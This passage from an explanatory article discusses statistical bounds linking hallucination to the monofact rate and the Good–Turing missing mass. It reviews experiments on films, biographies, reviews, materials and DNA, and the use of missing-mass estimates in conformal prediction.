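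This is a problem for rare types. If only 10,000 of the million documents report lunches, and 6,000 of those lunches occur once, the monofact rate is 0.006, which is too small to give a bound. Treating the 10,000 lunch documents as a separate sample works better, because the rate is then 0.6 and the sampling term 0.062. At least about 54% of the lunches the model reports are then false, provided that it is calibrated on lunches and the other documents contain no information about them.

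Separate types also help with documents that state several facts. The original setting allows one factoid per document, but Corollary 4 allows one of each type. A biography can therefore contribute a birthplace, a college and an employer to three different counts.

### Experiments with films and biographies

Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns ran the most direct experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (journal version, February 2026). They started with facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which makes a few facts very common and leaves many rare. They could vary the monofact rate by changing the shape of the distribution, while still drawing the training statements independently.

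The experiment used bigram models, each trained on 10,000 statements. A bigram model chooses each item using only the one before it. After a director's name, for example, it chooses from all the genres that followed that name in training, regardless of which film they described. Each model then generated 10,000 statements, and any not on the full list of true facts counted as hallucinations.

As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miao and Kearns say that this roughly matches a slope of one half, but the theorem does not contain that slope. It subtracts miscalibration from the whole monofact rate, so a hallucination rate of half the monofact rate is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration accounts for the other half, apart from the small terms.

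At a monofact rate of 100%, the miscalibration would have to be at least about 0.44, after allowing for a sampling term of 0.06, which is not negligible with only 10,000 statements. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate, as the bound requires. But Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide rather than checking the inequality, and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the relationship more strongly than its size.

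Calculating miscalibration requires the true distribution, which Miao and Kearns knew because they had created it. For other data, they propose replacing the miscalibration term with √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D measures how much the distribution of training statements across the probability groups differs from that of the model's output. They also add a term for sampling error, which is 0.027 for 200 groups and 100,000 statements at 99% confidence.

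This replacement fails for a model that only repeats its training statements, each as often as it occurred. D is zero for such a model, so with a large sample the formula would imply that it hallucinates at nearly the monofact rate, but it never hallucinates. The sampling inequality in the proof needs groups chosen independently of the sample, and these groups come from a model trained on that sample. Comparing the model with new documents would avoid the problem. The experimental results are not affected, because Miao and Kearns calculated their reported miscalibration values from the true distribution.

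They also tested whether deliberately miscalibrating a model would reduce hallucination. In bigram models trained on 5,000 statements, counting 312 of the statements twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every statement twice had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on made-up biographies with seven details each. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when the training set had a lower monofact rate. In one experiment with T5-Small, a model from 2020, the monofact rate was 27.65%. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

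The repeated 5% of examples then made up about a third of the training text. The model's accuracy at completing prompts, such as one asking for a person's birthday, stayed roughly level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

The result also depended on the type of model. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models. Those GPT-2 models benefited by 8–10% when the repetition came early instead. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

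Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making a model more confident about the repeated facts, so that it states uncertain ones less often. A model can hallucinate less in this way without having learned any more facts. For example, if half of a model's statements are false and it then devotes 40% of its output to a few true facts, the share of false statements falls to 30%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might state the repeated facts too often, and advise developers to check which examples they emphasise.

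The fine-tuning data had monofact rates of up to 99.8%, but the highest rates probably do not estimate the missing mass. With 10,000 independent draws from 10,000 biographies, the expected monofact rate is at most about 37%, however likely each biography is to be drawn. If those biographies were the whole population, a training set with 99.8% singletons would contain nearly all of them, leaving almost no missing mass. The rate in the T5-Small experiment is low enough to have come from independent draws.

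### Experiments with new statements

Das and Srivastava repeated the biography experiment with simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to four words. They found that the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were equal, because every generated biography that was not in the training data was false. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising when the details have so little structure. The models that used at least three previous words rarely produced anything new.

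For a harder test, they used 2,350 different customer reviews of at most 20 words. They trained models that used the previous one to six words, and measured how many generated texts were absent from the training data. They labelled about 900 of the new texts themselves and also asked four language models to judge the output. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. The result was similar when they ignored new texts that were very close in meaning to a training review.

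However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so a sentence praising a meal that nobody ate would pass. Models that use more previous words copy more of their training data, which reduces both innovation and nonsense, so the two rates could move together for reasons unrelated to factual knowledge. The experiment also cannot test the effect of the monofact rate, because every review occurred once after the researchers removed duplicates, which made the rate 100% for every model.

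In their experiments on scientific discovery, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted combinations of elements rather than individual materials. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set that contains each once has two singletons if we count materials, but none if we count combinations.

DNA has no such natural groups. The researchers trained models to propose a change to a sequence of 200 bases (the chemical units of DNA) so that it would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted a sequence as a singleton if no other training example shared more than 150 bases with it. A different cutoff could give a different count.

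The experiments in both fields used training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100% and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. A model made a discovery if it reproduced the exact material or DNA change in a test example. For materials, the test formulas had entered the database after the training snapshot. With 16 attempts per formula, gpt-oss-20b's success rate rose from 21.3% when the training set had no singletons to 27.8% when it had only singletons. Discovery increased with the monofact rate for both models in both fields.

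Training sets with more singletons usually contain more distinct combinations, which might explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers made training sets with 10,000 examples of exactly 5,000 combinations and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 40%. Discovery still increased with the rate, but because both totals were fixed, the examples also covered the combinations less evenly. With no singletons, every combination occurred twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations occurred once and the other 1,000 occurred six times each.

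The rise in hallucinations described earlier occurred for materials from the training snapshot. For the later materials, 98–99% of the output was new at every rate, and hallucinations fell as discoveries rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the source, since 72.3% of the later materials had a combination of elements absent from training.

### Counting a model's own answers

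We can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to a trained model's answers. If we ask the model the same question several times, the share of answers that occur only once estimates the probability that the next answer will be new. The answers are independent if each attempt starts afresh with the same settings, so this avoids many of the problems with training documents.

This missing mass is the probability of answers the model has not yet given, whereas the one in the hallucination bound is the probability of facts missing from its training data. A model that always gives the same wrong birthday has an estimate of zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give an estimate of 1, which means only that another attempt would probably produce a new date.

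In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when a list of sampled answers is likely to be incomplete. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set a threshold for building sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But a set made from a few samples cannot contain the correct answer if the model never gave it, so the researchers add an option called "everything else". Including it guarantees that the set contains the correct answer, but makes the set much less useful.

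Their method queries the model until another answer would do little to reduce the missing mass, then uses the estimated missing mass to decide whether to include "everything else". A language model groups answers with the same meaning before the count.

Suppose ten attempts give one answer four times, two answers twice each and two answers once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. The estimated reduction from one more attempt is

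2N₂/t²,

where N₂ is the number of answers given twice and t is the number of attempts. Here it is 4/100, or four percentage points. This is almost the same as the correction for the bias of the Good–Turing estimate, because the bias also comes from the difference that one draw makes.

With so few answers, the general margin of error is useless. The formula that OpenAI's preprint restates gives a two-sided margin of 170 percentage points for ten answers at 95% confidence, and reducing it to ten points takes about 2,600 answers. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that estimation is difficult with few attempts, but their coverage guarantee does not depend on an accurate estimate. The guarantee comes from the questions with known answers and holds on average over questions, provided that new questions are of the same kind. A poor estimate only makes the sets less informative.

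They compared their method with two earlier ones on three reasoning datasets, using about the same number of attempts for each method and adding an "everything else" option to the earlier methods. On school mathematics problems with a target of 95% coverage, their method achieved 95% and included this option in 16% of its sets, compared with 70% and 61% for the others.

Uzunoglu and colleagues use a similar count to estimate how many of a model's new proposals are arbitrary guesses rather than plausible candidates. They treat a false formula as arbitrary if it occurs only once in 16 attempts. The estimated share of arbitrary guesses barely changed with the monofact rate, which suggests that the additional discoveries did not come from a change in this share. But 16 attempts cannot reliably separate the two kinds of proposal. If a model proposes a plausible formula 3% of the time, and the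 formula appears at least once in the 16 attempts, it has about a 79% chance of appearing only once.
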